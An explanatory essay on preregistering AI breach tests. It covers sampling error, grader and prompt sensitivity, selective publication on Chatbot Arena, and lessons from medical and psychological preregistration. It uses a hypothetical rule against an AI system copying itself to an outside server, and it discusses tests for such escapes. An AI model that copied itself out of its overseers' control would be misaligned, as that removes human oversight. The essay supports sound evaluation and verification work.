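# Preregistered Test Protocols for Deciding Whether an AI System Broke a Rule

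## What is a preregistered test, and why would it matter for proving a breach?

Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's questions, methods and decision rule, with a date that outsiders can verify, before anyone knows the results. Medicine and psychology adopted it because researchers who choose their methods after seeing the data can pick ones that favour the answer they hoped for, often without meaning to. Tests of AI systems have the same weakness. Governments and companies have begun to discuss red lines, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. If they agree on one, someone will eventually have to test whether a particular system has crossed it. The tester chooses the prompts, the number of attempts, the standard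 for grading the answers and when to stop, and any of these choices can change the verdict. In a preregistered test, the tester makes these choices beforehand and records them in a dated document called the protocol.

### How testers measure a language model

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in small pieces. It usually chooses each piece partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt the first time and answer it fully the second. A setting called temperature influences how much the outputs vary. Each attempt at a prompt or task is called a run, and careful testers repeat runs because the results can differ. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study of three commercial models, requested a temperature of zero, the most predictable setting, and still ran five trials per model for each of its physical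 frameworks.

Testers often test a model together with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The record of a run is then a long log of actions instead of a single reply.

A grader, which can be a person or a program, must then judge the output. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes several kinds of grader: human experts, programs that compare an answer with a known truth, and language models that score answers against a rubric written by specialists. The institute calibrates the language models against human scores. Some tasks need hardly any judgement, such as a "capture the flag" exercise, where the system either finds an item hidden in a target computer or doesn't. Deciding whether a hedged, half-complete reply amounts to help with something forbidden takes much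 more judgement, and two competent graders may well disagree. The score is usually the share of runs that the grader marked one way.

### When the result is an accusation

Most such testing is done to learn something. The AI Security Institute tests in tiers, and a surprising result from a quick automated test triggers slower, more thorough work. A mistake in the first tier wastes some effort, but the next tier will probably expose it.

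A breach test, by contrast, is supposed to establish whether a system crossed a red line, and depending on the result, another party may face a fine, a forced withdrawal of its product or a public charge of breaking a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The party being tested has lawyers and engineers who will look for weaknesses in the test. They will ask whether the prompts belonged to the class that the agreement covers, how many earlier batches the tester ran and left out of the results, who ruled on the borderline answers and whether that person knew the tally at the time, and why testing ended at, say, run 140.

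Even a guilty party can fairly ask those questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that companies under audit should be able to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, with arbitration for disagreements that remain after the review. They reserve the phrase "treaty-grade verification" for findings that hold up even if the audited party takes every available opportunity to deceive. A breach test between rival states must also convince a party that suspects the tester of cutting corners.

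### Two invented rules

Two made-up rules will serve as examples from here on. Neither comes from any law or treaty.

The rate rule: a system may give prohibited help in no more than 1 in 100 requests of an agreed class. (Think of requests for help with breaking into computer networks.)

The absolute rule: a system must never copy itself to an outside server.

Both rules resemble ones in real debates. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, cites a strict rate rule from civil aviation, where regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one in a billion flight hours. The absolute rule resembles an example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which would prohibit systems *capable* of replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation. The invented rule is narrower. It forbids only the act, not the capability, which makes a breach easier to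 recognise.

The rate rule covers a huge population of requests, and testers will never send most of them, so they have to infer the rest from a sample. One prohibited answer doesn't prove a breach, because the rule allows some, and two in a hundred don't prove much either. To reach a verdict, the tester needs a sample drawn from the agreed class of requests and a statistical threshold for how many violations in a given number of runs count as a breach.

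A single occurrence is enough to prove a breach of the absolute rule, so no statistics are needed. Any dispute is then about whether the event is authentic and correctly graded. It is authentic if this version of this system did it, the logs are genuine, and the server was an outside server, not a dummy the testers had set up in their own laboratory. The software in the physics study helps in a small way by comparing the model identifier returned after every call with the version fixed beforehand, and aborting if the two differ. Correct grading means applying the rule's words to what happened, which includes deciding whether half a copy counts, or whether a copy counts if the tester's instructions asked for one.

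One genuine event can prove that a system broke the absolute rule, but even ten thousand clean runs cannot show that it will never copy itself. The AI Security Institute, writing before February 2025, judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. An accused developer might quote that judgment in its defence. The argument has some force against a finding under the rate rule, which depends on how well a sample represents the system's overall behaviour, but very little against a well-documented escape to an outside server.

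### Two ways to be wrong

A breach test can flag a system that complied (a false positive) or clear a system that broke the rule (a missed breach). Under the rate rule, lowering the risk of one error raises the risk of the other, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

Suppose the permitted rate of prohibited help is 1 in 100, and a tester makes 100 independent runs and treats two or more violations as a breach. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100 complies, but chance alone will lead the tester to accuse it wrongly in about 26% of such tests. The tester will also miss some real breaches, since a system that violates at twice the permitted rate will show at most one violation in about 40% of tests.

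If the tester instead requires four violations before declaring a breach, the false positive rate falls below 2%, but a system with double the permitted violation rate escapes detection in about 86% of tests. More runs would reduce both errors. With a fixed number of runs, raising the threshold gives the accused more protection and the people the rule was meant to protect less.

A test of the absolute rule can produce the same two errors, but from different causes. A false accusation comes from a forged log, a misidentified model or a grader who mistook the testers' dummy machine for the outside world. Testers usually miss a breach because they never created the situation in which the system would have copied itself.

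The developer and the government that hosts it fear a false accusation. Brundage and colleagues mention this concern in their paper on auditing, noting that audit evidence could help clear a company that had behaved responsibly. Rival states and the people exposed to the harm fear a missed breach. In an agreement between two AI powers, each side would fear a false accusation about its own systems and a missed breach in the other's. The tester also has reason to fear making a false accusation, because one that is publicly discredited makes the next harder to believe. *AI Red Lines* raises a related concern about crying wolf. Its example is a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, which looks needless in hindsight. That is a badly placed limit rather than a botched test, but the loss of credibility would be much the same.

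Setting the threshold at two violations or four determines who bears the risk of error, and the parties can argue about that openly before testing starts. If the tester sets the threshold after counting three violations, the tester is choosing the verdict.

### What the tester writes down first

Preregistration is the remedy for that last problem. FORRT's *Preregistration*, an entry in the glossary of a research-training project, describes a time-stamped plan that the researcher typically lodges with an independent party, such as a public repository. Third parties can then compare the plan with what the researcher did, and the more detailed the plan, the better they can judge any change. An embargo can keep the plan private for a time without changing its time stamp. This matters for AI tests because a developer who read the prompts early could prepare the system for them.

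SYNC Lab's *Preregistration*, a guide from a university research group, lists the minimum contents of a preregistration: hypotheses, design, sample, stopping rule, exclusions, variables, planned analysis, and the criterion for confirming or rejecting a hypothesis. In a breach test, four choices matter most.

- **Prompts.** The protocol gives the exact wording, or a procedure for drawing prompts from the agreed class, so that the tester cannot keep the provocative ones and drop the rest.
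- **Sample counts.** It states how many prompts the tester will use and how many runs each one gets.
- **Grading rules.** It says what counts as a violation, who or what decides, and how to treat refusals and unclear answers.
- **Stopping criteria.** It says when testing ends, so that the tester can neither halt at a convenient tally nor carry on until one turns up.

The grading rule is probably the easiest of these to change without anyone noticing. According to the physics study, most criteria for judging language models are written in ordinary prose, which is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. Before collecting any production data, its researchers locked the verbatim prompts, the pass and fail criteria, and the judging scripts in a system that records every later edit. They could still have changed the criteria, but the change would have been visible.

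For the absolute rule, sample counts matter less because one event decides the case. The definitions of "copy" and "outside server" matter a great deal, and they are much easier to agree on before there is an incident someone could be blamed for.

A registered plan can still be a bad one, for example if its prompts do not represent the agreed class. A trustworthy registration date shows only that the tester did not fit the method to the result, and it lets others spot every deviation from the protocol.

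### Confirming and exploring

In a confirmatory test, the tester fixes the method and decision rule before seeing the data, while in an exploratory test the tester adapts them to what turns up. People use exploration to discover what deserves a confirmatory test, but a pattern that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be independent evidence for it.

One study can contain both confirmatory and exploratory analyses if it keeps them apart. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant. Its researchers first evaluated 14 available models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the finished protocol and rules for which future models would qualify. They ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model to appear after that date. They labelled their analyses of five later models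 exploratory, even though they had fixed that protocol in advance too.

Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would and changing approach based on its answers. The AI Security Institute's experts sometimes work through set steps of a scenario and sometimes start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. They usually test each scenario only once. An authentic red-team discovery can therefore settle a case under the absolute rule, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a system exceeds a rate of 1 in 100.

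Elicitation means getting the most out of a model through better prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. Testers who do too little of it underestimate the system. They can also overestimate it if they tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Elicitation and red-teaming both depend on adapting along the way, which fits poorly with a fixed protocol. Brundage and colleagues favour preregistration but also call loosely structured red-teaming essential.

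### Does any red line have a test attached?

As of early December 2026, there are apparently no preregistered test procedures for proving that an AI system broke a rule. No official statement says so outright, but the people who would know are still asking for such procedures. On November 24, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of two leading AI companies made similar requests at a council meeting two months earlier. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use.

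Some limits already exist. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the European Union's bans on certain applications and the understanding between the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. These mostly restrict what people and institutions do with AI, and an inspector would check them through records and chains of command more than by running prompts. The campaign suggests that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could develop standard auditing protocols for limits on how systems behave. *AI Red Lines* lists verification among its open research questions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how governance goals could become concrete, checkable claims. It concludes that workable arrangements will need further research and testing.

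## How can a tester's choices create a breach, or hide one?

A government that wanted to test a system against the rate rule today would have to make up its own method. Suppose its tester sends 1,000 requests from the agreed class. The developer's safety filter blocks 600 of them before they reach the model, and the model gives prohibited help in 8 of the other 400. If the tester counts the blocked requests as handled safely, the rate is 0.8% and the system complies. If the tester counts only the requests that reached the model, the rate is 2%, double the 1% limit.

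Both counts are defensible. The filter is part of the product, so the developer deserves some credit for it. But a filter that reacts to certain words stops only people who haven't learned to avoid them. Without a protocol, the tester can look at both counts before deciding which argument is better.

Choices like this one are called researcher degrees of freedom. In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that making such choices without disclosing them can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

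### How many possible tests become one result

A tester has to settle many such questions, and nine questions with three options each allow 19,683 different tests. The tester tries some of them, looks at the results, then picks one and publishes it. Readers see a sensible method and a result, but not the other versions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, calls this process the "garden of forking paths", a phrase from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

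An honest tester can still bias the result. Someone who expects a breach may look for bugs in the grading software when the tally of breaches is low and accept the tally when it is high. Gelman and Loken pointed out that even a single analysis can mislead if the researcher would have made a different choice had the data looked different.

Running more tests raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a system complies, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach. The chance that twenty independent tests all clear the system is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A tester who reports only the alarm can truthfully say that it came from a test with a 5% error rate.

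Real tries are rarely independent. If a tester gives the same grader twenty differently worded instructions for grading the same 100 answers, most answers will get the same grade every time, and the twenty results will tend to agree. The chance of a false alarm then lies between 5% (if all twenty always agree) and 64% (if they are independent). Outsiders can't work out where in that range it falls unless they know which tries the tester made and how much they overlapped. Twenty clean results that share one badly chosen set of prompts are also much weaker evidence that the system followed the rule than twenty clean results from separate tests.

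The calculation covers only false alarms that arise by chance, which a tester can reduce by adding runs. For AI, the choice of phrasing matters more, because a model may reliably refuse one phrasing of a request and reliably answer another. If a tester searches through phrasings and reports the one that worked, any sceptic can reproduce the result. The result is still misleading under the rate rule if hardly anyone in the agreed class would phrase the request that way.

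### The choices in an AI test

The tester first has to choose which version of the model to test. Companies often have several versions under similar names, and a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In April 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). A regulator can learn little about the version the public uses from a safety result for a special version.

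The wording and format of the prompts can also change the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested leading models on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. Asking the same question with or without multiple-choice options typically changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model could score 90% on a bias test with the options and 99% without them. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects format and scoring together and doesn't show that the model itself became safer.

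Temperature can change whether a model refuses. A low setting may hide an answer that users would occasionally see at the normal setting.

The scaffold can matter too, though less predictably. In the main part of the study, Gringras compared direct prompting with three scaffolds across six models and 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate copies of the model and merges the replies, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so this scaffold also changed the question. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Because the effect reverses from one model to the next, no standard correction could allow for it.

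The token budget limits how much text a model can produce, and therefore how long it can work. Under the absolute rule, a system that runs out of budget halfway through copying itself is counted the same as one that would have stopped before finishing anyway.

Retries can turn a pass into a breach without any change in the model. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 0.5% chance of producing prohibited help. With one attempt per request, the system is comfortably within the rate rule. If the tester makes five independent attempts and counts a violation when any of them succeeds, about 2.5% of requests count as violations. The second method is legitimate, since real attackers do try again, but it measures how often at least one of five attempts succeeds rather than how often a single attempt does.

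After the runs, the tester has to decide how to handle refusals and output that the software can't read. Gringras found that replacing the language model grader with a simple program that spots refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, discarded 4.6% of the grader's verdicts because their format was unreadable. Zhang's main conclusions held when these verdicts were handled in other ways. Under a limit of 1 in 100, though, the discarded share alone is more than four times the permitted rate.

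Zhang mainly studied the grader. One language model graded six models' answers to 400 harmful requests under twelve sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, and much of that range came from changes in phrasing alone. Across the six models together, the rate varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm, and by 3.5 points for cybercrime, which is still a large variation when the permitted rate is 1%.

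Graders do better in other tests. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that language models correctly judged whether answers were accurate 96.5% of the time on average. They consider the graders broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But the graders' leniency fell by 28.9 points with more detailed instructions, and by as much as 56.1 points with a different grading model. A grader that is wrong 3.5% of the time is accurate enough to compare a model that misbehaves in 10% of cases with one that misbehaves in 40%, but not to enforce a 1% limit, unless the tester knows whether its errors tend to overcount or undercount misbehavior.

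### Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much a tester's choices can change a conclusion. The question was whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates closer to the first number heard. For example, people who first hear a very high figure for the length of a river will usually guess higher.

The simulation combined nine models from three families (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama), three kinds of background instruction, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five estimation questions, and two rules for handling extreme answers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version, Vaccaro calculated an index on which zero means no anchoring and a positive number means the anchor pulled the estimate towards itself. People typically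 score between 0.3 and 0.6.

The results ranged from strongly negative, where the models moved away from the anchor, to above 1, a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Vaccaro points out that the researcher could even test a larger set of models, select three from different families that show consistent anchoring, and report only those, which would sound like a robustness check.

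The simulation provides little direct evidence about safety tests because it contained no harmful requests, refusals or limits to enforce. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The full range also overstates a breach tester's freedom. An accusation concerns one system, so the tester can't choose among nine models, and only 54 of the 2,430 versions apply to any single model and question. Some of the spread presumably reflects real differences between models and questions. Still, the simulation shows that reasonable-looking choices can reverse the sign of a finding about a language model, and the work of Zhang and Gringras suggests that safety measurements have a milder form of the same problem.

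### Searching for a failure, or for a pass

In Zhang's study, the measured rate of harmful answers from one of the six models, MiniMax M2, ranged from 0.0% to 4.2% depending on the grader's instructions. An accuser could publish 4.2% and the developer 0.0% from the same evidence, without either altering a record. Under six of the twelve sets of instructions, the grader split each answer into separate claims and called the answer harmful if any one claim gave usable dangerous information. Five of those six sets produced rates above 1%. Under the other six, the grader made a single overall judgement, and every rate was below 1%.

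Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so we can't tell from the study which figure is closer to the truth. The 400 requests also weren't a sample from any agreed class. Still, the other five models stayed above 3% under all twelve sets of instructions, so in a test with a 1% limit, the wording would have changed the verdict only for the model close to the limit.

Under the absolute rule, a real escape is a breach no matter how many scaffolds the tester tried first. But a long search gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader misreads one harmless log in 10,000 as an escape, a search through 10,000 harmless logs will produce one false accusation on average. That is a reason to carefully check any log graded as an escape, which takes much less work than checking all of them.

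A developer can also search for a pass by running several tests in private and publishing only one that passes. If two violations in 100 runs count as a breach, a system that breaks the rule at twice the permitted rate still passes about 40% of tests. If the developer runs five fresh tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

The best-documented case of private testing followed by selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, where scores measure popularity rather than safety. Visitors to the site write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operators let companies test unreleased variants privately and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main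 leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard.

To see how much a company might gain from this practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

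LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It argued that the simulated gains reflected an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

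LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. The identical copies differed by no more than chance would allow, and votes collected after a variant is chosen correct for any luck in that choice. Fresh votes can't remove real differences between variants, but LMArena sees no harm in those because it thinks a benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is a fair answer for a popularity ranking if the public gets the variant that earned the score. The customised Llama 4 shows that this doesn't always happen.

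The leaderboard has kept the practice, with some safeguards. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 30, 2026), a score based on votes cast before a model's release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site will publish the score. A company can still withdraw an unreleased variant partway through testing, and it receives the results privately.

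The rule about fresh votes would be worth copying in a breach test because it amounts to a new test after the choice is final. Private withdrawal would be a serious gap, because a regulator who sees one clean result needs to know whether it was the only test or the best of 27. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test at once, perhaps to three.

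### When an experiment costs a dollar

Some researchers see little reason to preregister very cheap experiments. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes them on preregistering a study that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds: "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Experiments with human subjects are expensive, so researchers get few attempts and readers can seldom repeat them, whereas anyone can rerun a one-dollar experiment or change its wording.

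The objection grew out of exploratory work in which nobody faced a penalty if a result turned out to be fragile. Horton (2023), the original single-author version of the paper, reported spending about $50 on all its experiments and presented them mainly as a way to try out ideas before studying real people.

In a revision dated February 2026, Horton and his co-authors concede that researchers can easily try prompts until one gives the answer they want. They propose that researchers show their results under many variations of the prompt and publish their code. The three economists did both. In one experiment, they asked models whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated it in ten languages, with ten alternative stories, and with ten more stories that a model had written to change the answers. They report that the main effects persisted.

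Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the low cost. Expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and when that limit disappears, something else has to replace it. She compares this to meta-analysis, in which researchers pool existing studies. Reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing, yet registries for such reviews now have wide support, because the choice of which studies to include can change the answer. She also argues that public code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment but doesn't reveal earlier versions. Reviewers and rival researchers would have to find those themselves, and they often won't.

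Horton and his co-authors are mostly right about exploratory work on public models, where a sceptic with $20 can learn more by varying the prompt than by reading a registration. Their first remedy also addresses a weakness in preregistration that Bell and Kampman (2021) described in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. A registered analysis is still only one of several reasonable analyses, and another may not support the same conclusion.

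A breach test lacks most of the conditions their argument depends on. The developer may withdraw or update the model before anyone can repeat the test. The prompts may be too dangerous to publish. Long scaffolded runs and expert graders cost much more than a dollar. The accusation may cause harm well before an independent group finishes checking it. On these points, Vaccaro's reply is stronger.

The low cost of testing strengthens the case for registration, because a tester who can explore for a few dollars can also afford to register a protocol afterwards and run a separate test on new requests from the agreed class. The requests have to be new because rerunning a prompt that the tester picked for its result will mostly give the same result again.

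The two approaches also combine well. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can register a set of variations, together with a rule for combining the results. That rule needs as much care as any other choice, because it can change the verdict. Across Zhang's twelve sets of instructions, MiniMax M2's median rate is 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit, but its average is about 1.6%, which is over the limit.

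## What happened when medicine and psychology began registering studies in advance?

Leading medical journals have required preregistration since 2005, and many psychologists adopted it during the 2010s. Researchers in both fields who tried to measure its effects found that the share of studies reporting success fell sharply in some places and hardly changed in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether anyone compares the finished report with the plan.

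### Buried trials and switched outcomes

A clinical trial tests a treatment by giving it to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to the rest. The company paying for the trial has a financial stake in the result and may leave the trial unpublished if the drug does badly. A research team can also publish the trial but change which measurement counts as the main result. Suppose a team plans to count heart attacks, finds no difference between the groups, and then notices that patients on the drug had lower blood pressure. If the paper presents blood pressure as the main result, readers will think the trial succeeded. Researchers call this outcome switching, and a doctor can't detect it without knowing what the team originally planned.

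People had complained about both practices for decades, and the complaints grew much louder in 2004. According to Krleža-Jerić (2005), two reviews of antidepressants for childhood depression set off an international outcry that year over undisclosed trial results, and legal proceedings followed.

That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a new rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its 11 member journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 only if the team had registered it by the time the first patient joined. The entry had to give the hypothesis, the target number of patients, the primary outcome (the main result the trial is designed to measure) and the secondary outcomes. The registry had to be free, public and run by a non-profit body.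 The editors knew of only one that qualified, the US National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov.

The editors argued mainly that medical practice usually changes in response to a body of studies, so a hidden trial distorts the evidence even if every published trial is honest. They exempted from registration early trials that look for major toxicity.

De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) reported in *Update on Trials Registration* that some companies had registered trials but entered "investigational drug" in place of the drug's name. In response, the editors adopted a list of 20 required items and warned that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate.

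The US Congress made registration a legal requirement for many trials in 2007. *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, a summary of the law, gives the deadline as 21 days after the first participant enrols, which is laxer than the journals' rule. But unlike the journals, Congress could also require sponsors to post their results even if they never wrote a paper. Sponsors generally have to do this within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, and those who don't may face fines or lose federal grants.

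### Fewer heart treatments seemed to work

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All of the teams that published in 2000 or later had registered their trial before publication, while none of the earlier teams had.

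| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 (30 trials) | Published in 2000 or later (25 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 57% to 8%. But since every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

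Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline in successful trials. The share of trials using a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%), so later treatments probably weren't being compared with stronger alternatives. Industry influence was also an unlikely cause, since it should produce more successes, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or donated medicines. A shortage of good new drugs doesn't fit well either, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. Kaplan and Irvin took two other explanations more seriously: ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for an added treatment to achieve, and the institute had become directly involved in designing and running most of the trials. They did not claim that registration caused the decline.

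Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are often easier to change than heart attacks or deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used such a measure as their primary outcome. Also, 12 of the 25 were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so their teams probably registered most of them after they had started.

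Still, registration probably explains part of the drop, although nobody can tell from these data how much. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a registered primary outcome, those teams could have presented the successful measure as the main result, and the later success rate might then have looked much like the earlier one.

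The evidence on unpublished trials is weaker. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers psychiatric and neurological drugs that American regulators approved between 2005 and 2014. Of 29 trials without a positive result that predated the 2007 law's requirements, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. All 6 such trials that the law covered appeared in a journal, one of them with a misleading interpretation. This is an improvement, but six trials are too few to rule out chance.

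Compliance with the reporting requirement is still patchy after almost two decades. An internal analysis by the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that very likely fall under it. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It also sends formal letters of noncompliance. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent went to two firms in October.

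The journals have not enforced their own rule consistently either. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most teams had registered late, typically about six months after the first patient enrolled. Journals eventually published 155 of the trials, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about one paper in six disclosed the problem.

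Blanco and colleagues also found that many authors who registered their trials late had misreported this when they submitted their papers. Of the 72 who answered a question about advance registration, 60 wrongly said they had done it. Editors had already flagged these trials as suspect, so the figures don't describe medical research in general, but they do show that an author's assurance is unreliable when nobody checks the dates.

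### What COMPare found when it checked

A registered plan exposes outcome switching only if someone checks it against the published report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at the University of Oxford did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, using the protocol or registry entry that the researchers had written before the trial began. They judged the reports by CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change and explain it.

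Only 9 of the 67 trials met the standard. In the other 58, the authors had left out planned outcomes, swapped primary and secondary ones, or added new ones without saying they were new.

The 58 failures weren't equally serious, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to fail a trial. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. But 13 trials left at least one primary outcome unreported, and reports added an average of more than five new outcomes without declaring them. Goldacre and colleagues didn't investigate motives or whether the changes had altered any trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review of research on outcome switching, which included eight studies of its effect on statistical significance. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

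The Oxford group then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 80% of those it received, after an average of 150 days, and *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published theirs online.

The editors' explanations were mostly weak. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and protocol, but this had taken the Oxford researchers between one and seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* both said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, yet their articles included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended when it rebutted one set of criticisms.

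*Annals* made a better case. Its editors wrote that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is true, and an adaptive trial's protocol even specifies how the study may change partway through. But the Oxford group had accepted any change that the authors declared, so the editors' argument doesn't excuse the undeclared changes.

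The *Annals* editors also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date. The researchers' own work partly supports this. For one trial, they found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. With three plans, an author can pick whichever matches the result.

### How psychologists got to 61% false positives

Modern preregistration apparently began with research on the paranormal. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) trace it to Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology who edited a new journal in the field in the mid-1970s. Johnson wanted experimenters to state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting.

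Most psychologists paid little attention to the idea until 2011, when the social psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. His methods were fairly normal in the field, so readers had to either believe in precognition or doubt the methods. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) gave them good reason to doubt the methods.

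Psychologists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. If there is no real effect, then, about one study in twenty should find one anyway. Simmons and his co-authors simulated thousands of studies with no real effect and gave their imaginary researcher four freedoms:

- measuring two related outcomes and reporting whichever worked, or their average
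- adding 10 people to each group if the first 20 gave no significant result
- adjusting the analysis for the participants' sex, or not
- running three experimental conditions and leaving one out if that helped

Each freedom alone raised the false positive rate to somewhere between about 8% and 13%. All four together raised it to about 61%.

The three psychologists also ran a real experiment to show how absurd a publishable result could be. By choosing among measures and analyses, they obtained a statistically significant finding that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" lowered students' actual age by almost a year and a half, compared with listening to a different tune.

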